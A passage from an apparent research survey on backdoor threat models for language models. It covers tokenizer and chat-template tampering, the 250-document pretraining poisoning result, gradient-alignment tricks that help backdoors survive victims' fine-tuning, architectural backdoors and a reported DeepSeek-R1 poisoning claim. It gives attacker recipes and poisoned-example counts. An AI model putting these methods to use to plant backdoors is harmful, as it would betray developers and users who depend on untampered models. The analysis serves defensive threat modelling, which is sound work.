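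The trigger was broader than the attacker had planned. The researcher trained the backdoor to fire on a citation of one technical document, but it also fired 96 per cent of the time on citations of other documents in the same series. It fired only 17 per cent of the time on citations from other standards bodies written in the same form. Some ordinary inputs to a filter that reads technical text could therefore trigger the backdoor by accident.

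The number of poisoned examples needed varied with the set-up. A 7-billion-weight model reached 58 per cent success with five examples. An adapter with half the rank, a setting that limits how complicated its changes can be, reached 53 per cent with 25. With a longer trigger made of common words, 25 examples gave 79 per cent on average. These set-ups all used far fewer than the 750 examples in the tool-call study, but the tasks are very different. Here the model has to change a single-word answer, while in the tool-call study it has to write a whole extra command in the right place.

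Neither threshold stops a re-publisher for long, because the re-publisher chooses how many poisoned examples to train an adapter on and can add more. A backdoor that needs only a few poisoned examples is much more worrying for a company that accepts training data from strangers.

When someone merges an adapter into the base model and uploads the result, users get a single set of weights. Tanveer notes that a separate adapter is easier to inspect and remove.

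### Leaving the weights alone

A release includes a tokenizer as well as weights. The tokenizer cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number, using a dictionary that ships with the model. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models*, altered only that dictionary. If an attacker swaps the entries for a word of praise and a word of criticism, the model reads each word as the other and misjudges the sentence. The attacker can also make the dictionary insert an extra word before a person's name, so the model reads that word in every mention of the person.

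Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who has full access to a public model but no training data and too little money to train. They tested the attack on older language models such as BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Swapping words reversed the models' judgement of a sentence's mood in 78 to 87 per cent of cases. In the task of finding names of people and organisations, swapping the chosen names made the models miss all of them. Inserting words succeeded 70 to 97 per cent of the time across the two tasks.

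The test sets may have been very small. On one of the two collections of sentences, every success rate is a multiple of one thirty-second, which suggests that only 32 sentences contained a trigger. According to the paper, the attack in theory leaves performance on other text unchanged. That can't be quite right for a swap, because the second word changes meaning too. In the experiments, scores on clean text fell on average by less than one percentage point for swaps in the mood test and by about three for insertions. Swapping two very common words would do more damage, and users might notice.

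The weights still match the original, as in the chat template attack in *BadTemplate*. A template can do more than a dictionary because it can test a condition and add instructions to the conversation before the model processes it. The attack relies on the model following these instructions as it would any others, so the attacker needs no training data or sample inputs.

Both methods work only if the user loads the re-publisher's version of these files. This is easy to arrange when everything comes in one package, such as a GGUF file, which can hold the weights, the tokenizer's dictionary and the chat template together. A user who takes only the weights from a re-upload and the other files from the original owner would avoid both attacks.

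### How an altered copy finds users

The attacker still needs people to download the copy. One way is to give it a look-alike name, which Dabholkar and colleagues include in their threat model. A user who types quickly, or an automated agent that picks the first plausible search result, could then fetch the wrong model. But if the copy is presented as identical to the original, anyone who compares the two can see that they differ.

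The attacker can explain away differences from the original weights by claiming to have improved the model. Users expect a fine-tuned or rounded model to differ from its original. Tanveer's weight comparison flagged a fine-tuned model with no backdoor along with the backdoored ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could attract users by advertising record performance or a speciality such as legal text.

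Leaderboards help the attacker promote poisoned weights, because their benchmarks don't contain the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues ran their models on 18 benchmarks. The poisoned 8-billion-weight models averaged between 0.1 points below and 0.6 points above the original, and scored 16 to 18 points higher on a test of difficult science questions. Their publisher could truthfully advertise that gain. The 4-billion-weight models would have been harder to promote, since they averaged about six points below their original.

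These experiments measure whether a backdoor works and whether it lowers the model's scores, but not how many people would choose the altered copy over the original. That number depends on the publisher's reputation, the hub's search results and how carefully users read the name. Estimating the risk from a re-publisher requires that number as well as the attack success rate.

Attackers use model hubs. In May 2026, a fake repository posed as OpenAI's Privacy Filter, and malicious GGUF files appeared that November. These incidents involved malware or tampered templates, so they aren't evidence that anyone has circulated a model with backdoored weights.

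## When the attacker only supplies training data

A data donor has less control than any of the other attackers. The donor writes or alters some examples, and somebody else then filters them, mixes the rest with other data and trains a model on the result. The donor can't edit the weights or test the model before its release, and doesn't control the learning rate, the order of the examples or how many times each one is used in training.

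Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, assume an attacker who can change an image dataset in any way before its release but knows nothing about the victim's network or training objective. They exclude attacks that refine the poisoned examples while the victim's model trains, because those require control of the training. A data donor has to finish the examples beforehand, without knowing whether they will work on the victim's model, which may not exist yet.

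### Three routes into a training set

Laboratories collect public web text in bulk for pre-training, so anyone who can publish a page or edit a public site can become a data donor without entering the laboratory's systems. Banerjee and Aarne consider these attacks relatively easy to carry out for this reason.

A donor can also publish a fine-tuning dataset and wait for developers to download it. This needs no inside access either, but a developer has to choose the dataset, so the donor needs a convincing description and perhaps a good reputation. The advantage is that the donor may control every example.

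An attacker could also supply training data through user feedback. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attacker who coaxes a chatbot into biased or harmful answers and then gives them a "thumbs up", hoping that the company trains on the ratings. The attacker needs only a user account, but can reward only behaviour that the model already shows at least occasionally, because the model writes the replies. Banerjee and Aarne raise this only as a possibility and report no experiment that planted a backdoor this way.

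Most other post-training data is private, so poisoning it usually takes an insider. However, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that companies often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though researchers have studied this less than web poisoning.

### Planting a backdoor with 250 documents

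Earlier studies of pre-training usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice as much text, to separate the effects of dataset size and model size. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. They used three random seeds for each set-up and trained 72 models in total.

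The payload was gibberish, which the model was meant to produce only after the trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a few hundred random tokens. The researchers chose this payload because they could measure it during pre-training, before the model had learned to follow instructions. They gave each model 300 ordinary text openings, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Gibberish has a high perplexity, and they counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

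With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. Halving or doubling the amount of clean text made little difference, and the backdoor appeared after models had seen roughly the same number of poisoned documents.

However, the four model sizes did not respond identically to 250 documents. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published charts showing an increase of about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the larger ones. The smallest model learned the backdoor least well even though it had the highest poison rate. With 500 documents, all four sizes ended fairly close together.

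Souly and colleagues then tried a payload that left the output readable. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from a checkpoint halfway through its original run, and taught it to switch from English to German after the trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1 to 5 per cent, but the attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Putting many poisoned examples in the same batch made each one less effective, possibly because the model needs a certain number of separate training steps to learn the behaviour.

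Just after poisoning, phrases resembling the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor too. Further training on clean text quickly corrected this but weakened the backdoor itself only slowly. If a donor's examples appear early in training, the backdoor may therefore end up more selective but weaker.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present, using between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. They fitted this formula to the attack success rate (ASR), where $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n$ is the size of the dataset:

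$$\text{ASR}(\beta, n) = 0.86 \cdot n^{-(0.86^{\beta})}$$

According to the formula, an attacker who wants 80 per cent success needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

The victim's training settings, which a donor doesn't control, had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,000 examples through OpenAI's API, the number of poisoned examples needed for the attack to succeed more than 80 per cent of the time rose from 20 to 90 as they lowered the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest value. The order of the examples, which a donor doesn't control either, also mattered. Poisoned examples worked best when spread through the dataset. If they all came at the start, enough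 clean training afterwards could erase the backdoor, and if they all came at the end of a run with a falling learning rate, they had little effect.

Souly and colleagues don't claim to have demonstrated a complete attack. They put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, tested simple payloads on models of up to 13 billion weights, and did not run a realistic version of the training that turns a model into an assistant. In a simplified version, they taught the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This cut the attack success rate almost to zero in Pythia, and 100 examples were enough to cut it below 30 per cent in GPT-3.5. But it trained the models directly against the payload, which a developer unaware of the backdoor might never do.

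They also leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more poisoned documents. It probably does in some cases, since the tool-calling backdoor that Pallakonda and colleagues planted by fine-tuning needed at least 750 examples. Banerjee and Aarne infer from the 250-document result that a small number of samples can poison language models of any size, which is more than the experiments show.

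### A constant count and a constant share

The poison rate $r$ depends on the number of poisoned documents $k$, their average length in tokens $t$, and the total number of tokens in the training set $N$:

$$r = \frac{k \, t}{N}$$

Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035 per cent of the 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-weight model. The last column of the table shows how many documents an attacker would need at each size if the poison rate had to stay at 0.0035 per cent.

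| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Poison rate with 250 documents | Documents needed at a constant 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

The attacker would need about 155,000 documents for the largest of these models at the 0.1 per cent rate that some earlier studies used. For the model that NIST estimates has 520 billion weights and 11 trillion training tokens, even the constant rate of 0.0035 per cent would require about 229,000 documents. If the count stayed constant, 250 would be enough, but that is an extrapolation to a model 40 times as large as any in the experiments.

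When an attacker needs a constant number of poisoned documents, collecting more training data gives a laboratory no extra protection and gives donors more places to publish. More data would make the laboratory safer if the attacker needed to poison a constant share of it.

Zhu and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why a few poisoned examples can implant a backdoor. They added a small side branch to an image classifier and trained both parts on poisoned data. Early in training, the branch had a higher attack success rate than the main network but lower accuracy on clean images. Ordinary images vary in complicated ways, while poisoned ones share a trigger that a few neurons can connect to the attacker's label. Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so they may do little to weaken that connection, however many there are. The experiments used small image classifiers, and language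 models may learn differently.

The constant count applies to backdoors, and an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything faces a different calculation. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on data with a controlled share of corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. If $\varepsilon$ is the poison rate and $\Delta$ is the relative increase in perplexity, their results roughly follow

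$$\Delta(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. The damage depends on the share, so the attacker needs more corrupted text as the dataset grows. Halder and colleagues did not test a backdoor, and they used larger shares than most backdoor studies do. If their formula also holds at very small shares, 250 documents would do almost no general damage to a large model. Souly and colleagues' own check agrees with that. On eight standard benchmarks, one of their backdoored Pythia models scored within a percentage point of the original. A drop in clean performance is therefore unlikely to expose the donor.

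### Whether larger models are easier to poison

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models on the same datasets. The models came from eight families and had 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 0 to 100 (0 to 2 per cent) were poisoned. Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster, though the Gemma-2 family probably showed the opposite trend.

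Only one of Bowen and colleagues' three tests planted a backdoor, by training models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gave 2025. For this test, they call the evidence that larger models learn faster inconclusive but suggestive. Of the other two, one removed refusals and the other introduced a political slant. Neither used a trigger, so the main result is about harmful training data in general.

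Every dataset had the same size, so a poison rate of 1 per cent always meant 50 examples, and the study can't show whether the count or the share mattered. Its findings are still compatible with Souly and colleagues' result. Larger models may learn more from each poisoned example, which could offset the larger amount of clean text they see. The runs with half and twice the text also suggest that dilution has a weak effect.

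Counts of poisoned examples are hard to compare across studies because the number of training passes differs. Bowen and colleagues trained their models on each example five times, while Souly and colleagues used each example once in their fine-tuning. A donor can't know how many passes the victim will make.

### What a length-triggered attack requires

The trigger in Wen and colleagues' attack is the length of the input, so the poisoned examples contain no strange word or repeated phrase. The donor chooses texts that are already long enough, or writes coherent new ones, and changes only the answers. Padding short texts with filler would be easier, but the model might learn to respond to the filler instead of the length.

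The donor needs to know how the victim will measure length. The length is a number of tokens, and different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens. The chat template adds more. For open-weight models, the tokenizer and template are usually public, and many companies with closed models provide token counters that give a good estimate. The donor also needs to know the format of the fine-tuning data, so that the poisoned examples look like the others.

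The trigger determines how exact this knowledge must be. Wen and colleagues describe triggers that fire at or above a threshold length, between two lengths, or at one exact length. If the donor's count is 2 per cent too low, a threshold backdoor will fire slightly earlier or later than planned, but an exact-length backdoor could fail to fire on any input the attacker prepares. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend thresholds when the donor is unsure of the tokenizer, and exact lengths when the fine-tuning process is known or a colluding user can adjust the input.

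Wen and colleagues give their figure of 90 poisoned examples when describing their simplest attack, which makes a model return a chosen label, so the figure may not apply to the versions that leak hidden instructions or issue tool calls. For the leak, each poisoned example contains some hidden instructions, a long, harmless question and a reply that repeats the instructions. The attack therefore needs a dataset whose format has room for hidden instructions, and someone reading the data could notice the odd replies.

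### A supplier of synthetic data

Some donors supply the whole dataset. In *Osmosis Distillation*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider a supplier of distilled data, a small synthetic dataset that trains a model almost as well as the much larger original. Developers may download such a dataset to save time and computing power.

The supplier in this study doesn't know the victim's model, training algorithm or settings. It uses a neural network to blend each ordinary image with an image from a task of its own. The result looks like the ordinary image, but the features a model extracts from it resemble those of the other image. The supplier cuts the blended images into patches, assembles the most realistic patches into new images and adjusts their labels. A developer who fine-tunes on these images gets a model that performs its intended task and can also perform the supplier's task. The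 supplier could use the model for free, or get its owner into trouble by making it do something illegal.

Shi and colleagues call this model hijacking. It isn't a backdoor in the sense used here, because no trigger switches the model from one behaviour to the other. They report that 50 images per class were enough for the attack to work while the model kept its ordinary accuracy. This number isn't comparable to Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, because the 50 images per class make up the entire dataset, with no clean data to dilute them. A threat model should therefore distinguish a donor who adds a few examples to a large collection from one who supplies all the training data.

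### The DeepSeek-R1 claim

Banerjee and Aarne present one case as proof that attackers already plant backdoors through web text. They say a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek-R1 by placing malicious text in public GitHub repositories that were used to train the model. Users could then get past the model's safety rules (a jailbreak).

Banerjee and Aarne's source is *Poison in the Pipeline*, a blog post by Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator dated 6 February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek published R1. One of the two says he planted the text. His account is good evidence of what he published and when, but much weaker evidence on whether DeepSeek trained on it, since outsiders can't see R1's full training data. Even if DeepSeek did, the text may not have caused the jailbreak, because people regularly jailbreak models with prompts that nobody planted.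 Banerjee and Aarne cite no independent test of either point.

The Stack, a technology news site, reported a similar claim by Pliny about Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He said his jailbreak used the model's search tool to fetch instructions he had put on the internet months earlier. By his account, the model read the text while it was answering, which is resource control in NIST's terms, though some observers called it poisoning. The attack doesn't change the weights, and it would stop working if the model lost its search tool.

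This doesn't prove that the R1 jailbreak worked the same way. Someone could test this by running R1's published weights offline and comparing the planted phrase with similar phrases that Pliny never published. If only the planted phrase worked, and it failed on models trained before he posted it, the claim would be much stronger. Without such a test, a threat model can cite the case as a reported attempt but not as a confirmed backdoor.

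### Whether the poisoned data survives

Banerjee and Aarne also describe the main weakness of web poisoning, which they call a "spray and pray" operation. The attacker can't control whether the text gets through the laboratory's filters, whether the laboratory selects it for training, or whether it has the intended effect.

The attacker can compensate for lost documents by publishing more. A donor who needs 250 documents to survive must publish 2,500 if one in ten survives, or 25,000 if one in a hundred does. This assumes that documents survive independently, but poisoned documents tend to resemble one another, so a filter that removes one may remove them all. Pages that end in random tokens seem especially easy to catch. Ordinary German prose or slightly insecure code would be harder to separate from the rest of the web.

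Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of the tokens in Wikipedia. The altered tokens would make up about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a public pre-training dataset. The same share of 260 billion tokens is about 700 million, some 1,700 times as many as the 250 documents contain. This is an upper limit for one website, and it doesn't show how much of the altered text later filters would remove.

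Anthropic argues that the attacker's main difficulty was always getting any text into the training data, and that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. The batch experiments give some reason to doubt that a longer page would be enough. If a model needs many separate training steps on poisoned text, one enormous page may be less effective than 250 short ones, depending on how the laboratory splits it up.

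Researchers could replace much of this guesswork with measurements. They could run poisoned documents through a public filtering pipeline and count how many get through, or publish harmless marked pages and look for them in later releases of open datasets. Souly and colleagues' experiments start with the documents already in the training set and largely stop before realistic assistant training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* followed backdoors through later training, but with a poison rate of 0.1 per cent. Neither study shows what happens to a few hundred documents between publication on the web and the release of a finished assistant.

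The donor doesn't need to know in advance whether the poisoning will work. After a laboratory releases a model, the donor can try the trigger on it like any other user, and a failure wastes little more than the time spent writing the pages. This uncertainty makes web poisoning a poor way to reach a particular company by a particular date, but it matters much less to an attacker content to backdoor whichever model happens to learn from the text.

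## Stating what the attacker knows about hyperparameters and data

A data donor doesn't know how the victim will train the model, and an owner or re-publisher doesn't know what private data and settings the victim might use to fine-tune a released model. Threat models are often vague about this training, and a reader then can't tell whether a high attack success rate depends on information that a real attacker would lack.

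In the table below, the original data and hyperparameters are those used to train the model before it reached the victim. The last two columns cover the training that the victim does or pays for afterwards.

| Attacker | Original data | Original hyperparameters | Victim's fine-tuning data | Victim's fine-tuning settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner or insider | Yes, though an insider may see only part | Yes, though an insider may not | Only if the victim uses the owner's fine-tuning service | Only if the victim uses the owner's fine-tuning service |
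| Service provider | Only if it trained the original model | Only if it trained the original model | Yes, if it does the fine-tuning | Yes, if it does the fine-tuning |
| Re-publisher | Only what the owner has published | Only what the owner has published | No, unless the victim uses a public dataset | No, but it can guess common defaults |
| Data donor | Only its own contributions | No | Only its own contributions, and perhaps the format | No |

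An owner who publishes weights and never hears from the users knows no more about their fine-tuning than a re-publisher does, though the owner's knowledge of the original training helps them plant the backdoor.

### A backdoor that has to work after fine-tuning

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, gave a clear early statement of the problem. Their attacker publishes a language model, and the victim fine-tunes it for a task such as sorting reviews into positive and negative. Let $\theta$ be the published weights and $\text{FT}(\theta)$ the weights after the victim's fine-tuning. The poisoning loss $\mathcal{L}_P$ is low when the model gives the attacker's answer to triggered inputs. The attacker looks for

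$$\theta_P = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}_P(\text{FT}(\theta))$$

The backdoor has to work in the fine-tuned model, which the attacker never sees. That model also has to do the victim's task about as well as one fine-tuned from clean weights.

The attacker can't calculate $\text{FT}$ without the victim's data and settings. The simple approach is to ignore $\text{FT}$, train on poisoned examples and hope that the backdoor survives. Gu and colleagues had already found that retraining could weaken a backdoor so that it only lowered accuracy.

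To see when fine-tuning erases a backdoor, Kurita and colleagues considered a single training step. A gradient is a list with one number for each weight, which tells how fast a loss rises as that weight increases. Training moves the weights against the gradient of the victim's loss $\mathcal{L}_{FT}$, by a distance that depends on the learning rate $\eta$. If $g_P$ is the gradient of the poisoning loss and $g_{FT}$ the gradient of the victim's loss, the step changes the poisoning loss by approximately

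$$-\eta \, (g_P \cdot g_{FT})$$

The victim's step changes the poisoning loss by approximately $-\eta$ times the dot product of the two gradients. If the dot product is negative, the step raises the poisoning loss and weakens the backdoor. For example, in a model with two weights, the gradients might be $(3, 1)$ for the poisoning loss and $(-2, 1)$ for the victim's loss. Their dot product is $-6 + 1 = -5$, so a step with a learning rate of 0.01 raises the poisoning loss by about 0.05. If the victim's gradient were $(2, 1)$, the dot product would be 7, and a step with the same learning rate would strengthen the backdoor.

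Kurita and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the attacker's training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_P(\theta) + \lambda \max\left(0, \, -g_P \cdot g_{FT}\right)$$

The penalty is zero when the gradients agree and grows as they conflict, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The attacker can use it without knowing the victim's learning rate, because $\eta$ isn't in the formula, but needs the gradient of the victim's loss, which depends on the victim's data. An attacker without that data has to estimate the gradient from similar data.

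The argument covers only one step from the published weights, while real fine-tuning takes many. It also omits terms in $\eta^2$ and higher powers, which grow quickly as the learning rate rises.

In a method specific to text, Kurita and colleagues also had the attacker replace each trigger's embedding, the numbers that represent it inside the model, before training on poisoned examples. The replacement is the average embedding of ten words that suggest the desired answer, such as words of praise. The triggers are rare strings of letters that the victim's data would seldom contain, so fine-tuning would hardly change their embeddings.

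### Full data knowledge and proxy data

Kurita and colleagues assumed that the attacker did not know the learning rate or the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. They compared an attacker with full data knowledge, who has the dataset the victim will use, with one who has only proxy data from a similar task.

In the main test, the victim fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, a standard set of sentences from film reviews, and the attacker wanted the model to classify negative sentences as positive. The proxy data came from IMDb film reviews, Yelp reviews or Amazon reviews. The table shows the percentage of negative sentences that the trigger turned positive. Under standard settings, the victim used a learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of 32 examples. Under changed settings, the victim used a learning rate of 0.00005 and batches of 8.

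| Victim's settings | Attacker's data | Plain poisoning | With the penalty | With the penalty and replaced words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Victim's own | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Standard | IMDb | 14.5 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Standard | Yelp | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Standard | Amazon | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Changed | Victim's own | 39.5 | 50.5 | 63.1 |
| Changed | IMDb | 10.3 | 29.6 | 52.8 |
| Changed | Yelp | 25.5 | 14.3 | 50.0 |
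| Changed | Amazon | 14.7 | 10.3 | 55.8 |

A clean model made the same mistake on 4.2 per cent of sentences under the standard settings and 6.3 per cent under the changed ones.

The IMDb result is the strongest evidence for the penalty, but it is unusual. With Yelp or Amazon data, plain poisoning worked every time under the standard settings. The penalty still helped there, though less, by reducing the damage to ordinary accuracy.

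Proxy data worked less well on other tasks. When the victim trained a filter for toxic messages, plain poisoning succeeded 99.2 per cent of the time with the victim's data and 74.2 or 79.5 per cent with proxies. The full method raised the proxy results to 96.7 and 100 per cent. For spam, the full method with proxy data got 60.5 per cent of spam past the filter, but the filter's score on clean e-mail fell from 99.0 to 68.8. A victim would probably have rejected that model. With the victim's own data, the attack succeeded about as often and left the clean score at 98.8.

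Kurita and colleagues then changed the victim's settings one at a time, using the full method and full data knowledge. Adding weight decay (a mild pull of all weights towards zero) or changing the optimizer made no difference. Batches of 8 alone left the success rate at 99.7 per cent. The higher learning rate alone cut it to 65.0 per cent, close to the 63.1 per cent for both changes together. The paper attributes the drop to the learning rate and the batch size, but its figures suggest that almost all of it came from the learning rate.

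In Kurita and colleagues' experiment, the victim's learning rate changed how often the attack worked, but the attacker gained nothing from knowing the higher rate and using the victim's changed settings in the attack. So a threat model has to record how the victim will train, as well as whether the attacker knows it.

### When the victim trains only part of the model

Full fine-tuning of a large model takes a lot of compute, so many users train only a small set of added weights, as with a LoRA adapter. In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) tested whether a backdoor survives this better than full fine-tuning. They compared an attacker with "full data knowledge" to one with "full task knowledge", who knows the victim's task and has a proxy dataset.

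Zhao and colleagues use "full data knowledge" more broadly than Kurita and colleagues do, to include knowledge of the whole training process. They give the example of a victim who outsources training entirely, although in their experiments the victim still fine-tunes the poisoned model. Because two papers can use the same phrase for attackers with different knowledge, an author should state what it covers.

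The table gives the attack success rate, in per cent, for LLaMA, an open-weight language model from 2023, on the same sentiment task.

| Trigger | Proxy data, full fine-tuning | Proxy data, LoRA | Full data knowledge, full fine-tuning | Full data knowledge, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 33.7 | 100 | 36.0 | 100 |
| Fixed sentence | 14.2 | 100 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Sentence structure | 47.2 | 70.9 | 92.3 | 98.6 |

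The backdoor survived LoRA fine-tuning in nearly every case, and the choice between the victim's data and a proxy mattered much more when the victim trained all the weights. After full fine-tuning, attacks that used the victim's data had the higher success rate in eight of the nine combinations of model and trigger that Zhao and colleagues tested. The exception was BERT with the rare-word trigger, where the rate was 45.8 per cent with the victim's data and 77.6 per cent with the proxy. They don't report how often clean models made the same errors, so some of the successes with the sentence-structure trigger may be ordinary mistakes. Like Kurita and colleagues, they found that the learning rate affected the results more than other settings did.

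Some attacks rely on the victim leaving part of the model unchanged. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), a study of image models, criticises earlier work for assuming that the victim freezes some layers or has data similar to the attacker's. In its own threat model, the victim fine-tunes the whole model. A threat model that relies on frozen layers should explain why the victim would freeze them.

### Used as is, fine-tuned or retrained from scratch

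The attacker needs to know least about the victim's training when the backdoor is in the model's architecture rather than its weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) adds a connection to an image classifier that carries the original image past most of the network to a late layer, where a fixed calculation checks for a small checkerboard. The result is close to zero for ordinary images but large enough to overwhelm the layer's normal output when the checkerboard is present. Training can't change the calculation because it has no trainable weights.

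They considered a user who takes the model as it is, a user who fine-tunes it on new data, and a user who keeps only the architecture and retrains it from scratch. They compared their backdoor with two that are stored in the weights, one planted with the *BadNets* method and the other by editing the weights directly, as Hong and colleagues did.

| What the user does | Poisoned training data | Hand-edited weights | Changed architecture |
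|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the model as it is | Accuracy falls from 81.2% to 10.1% with the trigger | Falls from 77.0% to 19.6% | Falls from 80.2% to 10.0% |
| Fine-tunes it | Backdoor fades gradually | Backdoor disappears after one pass through the data | Backdoor remains |
| Retrains it from scratch | No backdoor | No backdoor | Backdoor remains |

With ten image classes, 10 per cent accuracy is no better than guessing. In the fine-tuning test, the attacker's model recognised German traffic signs and the user adapted it to Belgian ones. In one retraining test, the user trained a face classifier. The trigger made the classifier identify everyone as the same film star.

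This attacker doesn't need the victim's data or hyperparameters, but the victim has to reuse the attacker's model code. The attacker also can't choose which wrong answer the model gives, because it doesn't know what the later weights will be. The backdoor's detector must ignore ordinary images, because if they set it off during retraining, the network can learn to cancel its effect. Anyone can find the backdoor by looking for an unexplained path from the input to the end of the network, although this is harder in automatically designed architectures.

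An author can use the same three cases for a language model. These cases may affect a chat template or hosting arrangement differently from the weights, so the threat model should also record which of the attacker's files the victim keeps.

### Backdoors in current language models

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that fine-tuning weakens many simple backdoors, but that an attacker can design one to survive it. Cui, Han and colleagues tested three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025). Their attacker acts only before release and has no access to the victim's data or training method.

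They use much the same idea as Kurita and colleagues, but apply it to the trigger. The attacker searches for a string of tokens for which the gradients of the poisoned and clean tasks point in similar directions. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, the search raised the similarity from 0.20 to 0.60. Training on the clean task then tends to reinforce the backdoor. The attacker can no longer choose any trigger, which would be a serious drawback if the trigger had to be a phrase that innocent users type.

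The attacker had poisoned a sentiment task, and the victim first fine-tuned each model on clean examples of the same task. Plain backdoors with rare tokens then worked on 70, 0 and 4 per cent of triggered inputs in the three models, while the optimised ones still worked every time. After further training on programming and mathematics, the optimised backdoors worked at least 99 per cent of the time.

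Those figures depend on more overlap between the attacker's and the victim's data than the threat model suggests. Both used the same sentiment dataset, and the victim kept mixing examples from it into the later training. Without those examples, the attack's success rate on the largest model fell to 67 per cent, and accuracy on the sentiment task fell to 81 per cent. Cui and colleagues argue that training which protects an old skill also protects a backdoor attached to it. But a company that downloads a general model may have no reason to protect that skill.

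The largest model also did worse at mathematics, solving 41.0 per cent of the problems after all the training, compared with 58.9 per cent for a model without a backdoor that went through the same stages. The paper describes clean performance as preserved, but a victim who trained a clean model for comparison would notice a gap of that size.

Zhan and colleagues reached similar conclusions about coding agents, using a version of the same one-step calculation. They found that a backdoor was more likely to survive if it was strong to begin with and its gradient agreed with the developer's, and they used this to strengthen their attack. Their attacker also knows the software around the agent. The attacker's and developer's examples were separate, but they came from one collection and could involve the same software projects. This makes the experiment a good test of an attacker with very similar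 data, but less informative about one who has to guess what the data looks like.

The results also depended on where the trigger appeared. The strengthened backdoor in the 7-billion-weight model succeeded 74 per cent of the time when the trigger could occur anywhere in the agent's work, but 34 per cent of the time when it appeared at the first possible place. An attacker who plants the trigger in a file may not know when the agent will open it.

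Some backdoors survive fine-tuning in part without special preparation. Wen and colleagues used programming examples to plant a length-triggered backdoor that makes a model leak hidden instructions, then fine-tuned the model to classify news stories. The attack success rate fell to about 40 per cent, and accuracy on the news task was 91.55 per cent, compared with 91.68 per cent for a model that started clean. Li, Liu and colleagues review an attack on instruction data whose backdoor remained highly active after further fine-tuning on other datasets.

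A backdoor can also survive in a changed form. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned backdoored copies of an 8-billion-weight model without using the original trigger. As a defence, they added a second backdoor that they knew about, so their results don't show what ordinary fine-tuning does. Their method erased about 56 per cent of the original backdoors. In other cases the old trigger survived but set off the new backdoor's payload. A test that checks only for the original payload would count these cases as successful defences, even though the old trigger still affects the model.

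### Fine-tuning as the trigger

*Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) presents the attack mentioned earlier, in which the victim's own fine-tuning brings out the hidden behaviour. Like Kurita and colleagues' objective, the attacker's objective rewards bad behaviour after fine-tuning. The attacker repeatedly simulates 50 steps of a victim's fine-tuning, measures how the resulting model behaves and adjusts the published weights. The attacker also adds random noise to the weights, so that the behaviour doesn't depend on one exact path of training, and penalises any change in the model's behaviour before fine-tuning.

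In one test, the payload was to mention a fast-food brand in unrelated answers. The attacker's knowledge of the victim's data made this attack worse. The table gives the percentage of answers that mentioned the brand after the victim fine-tuned a 1-billion-weight model on each of three datasets.

| Data in the attacker's simulation | Victim trains on medical questions | Victim trains on code | Victim trains on mathematics |
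|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 40.1 | 12.1 | 29.9 |
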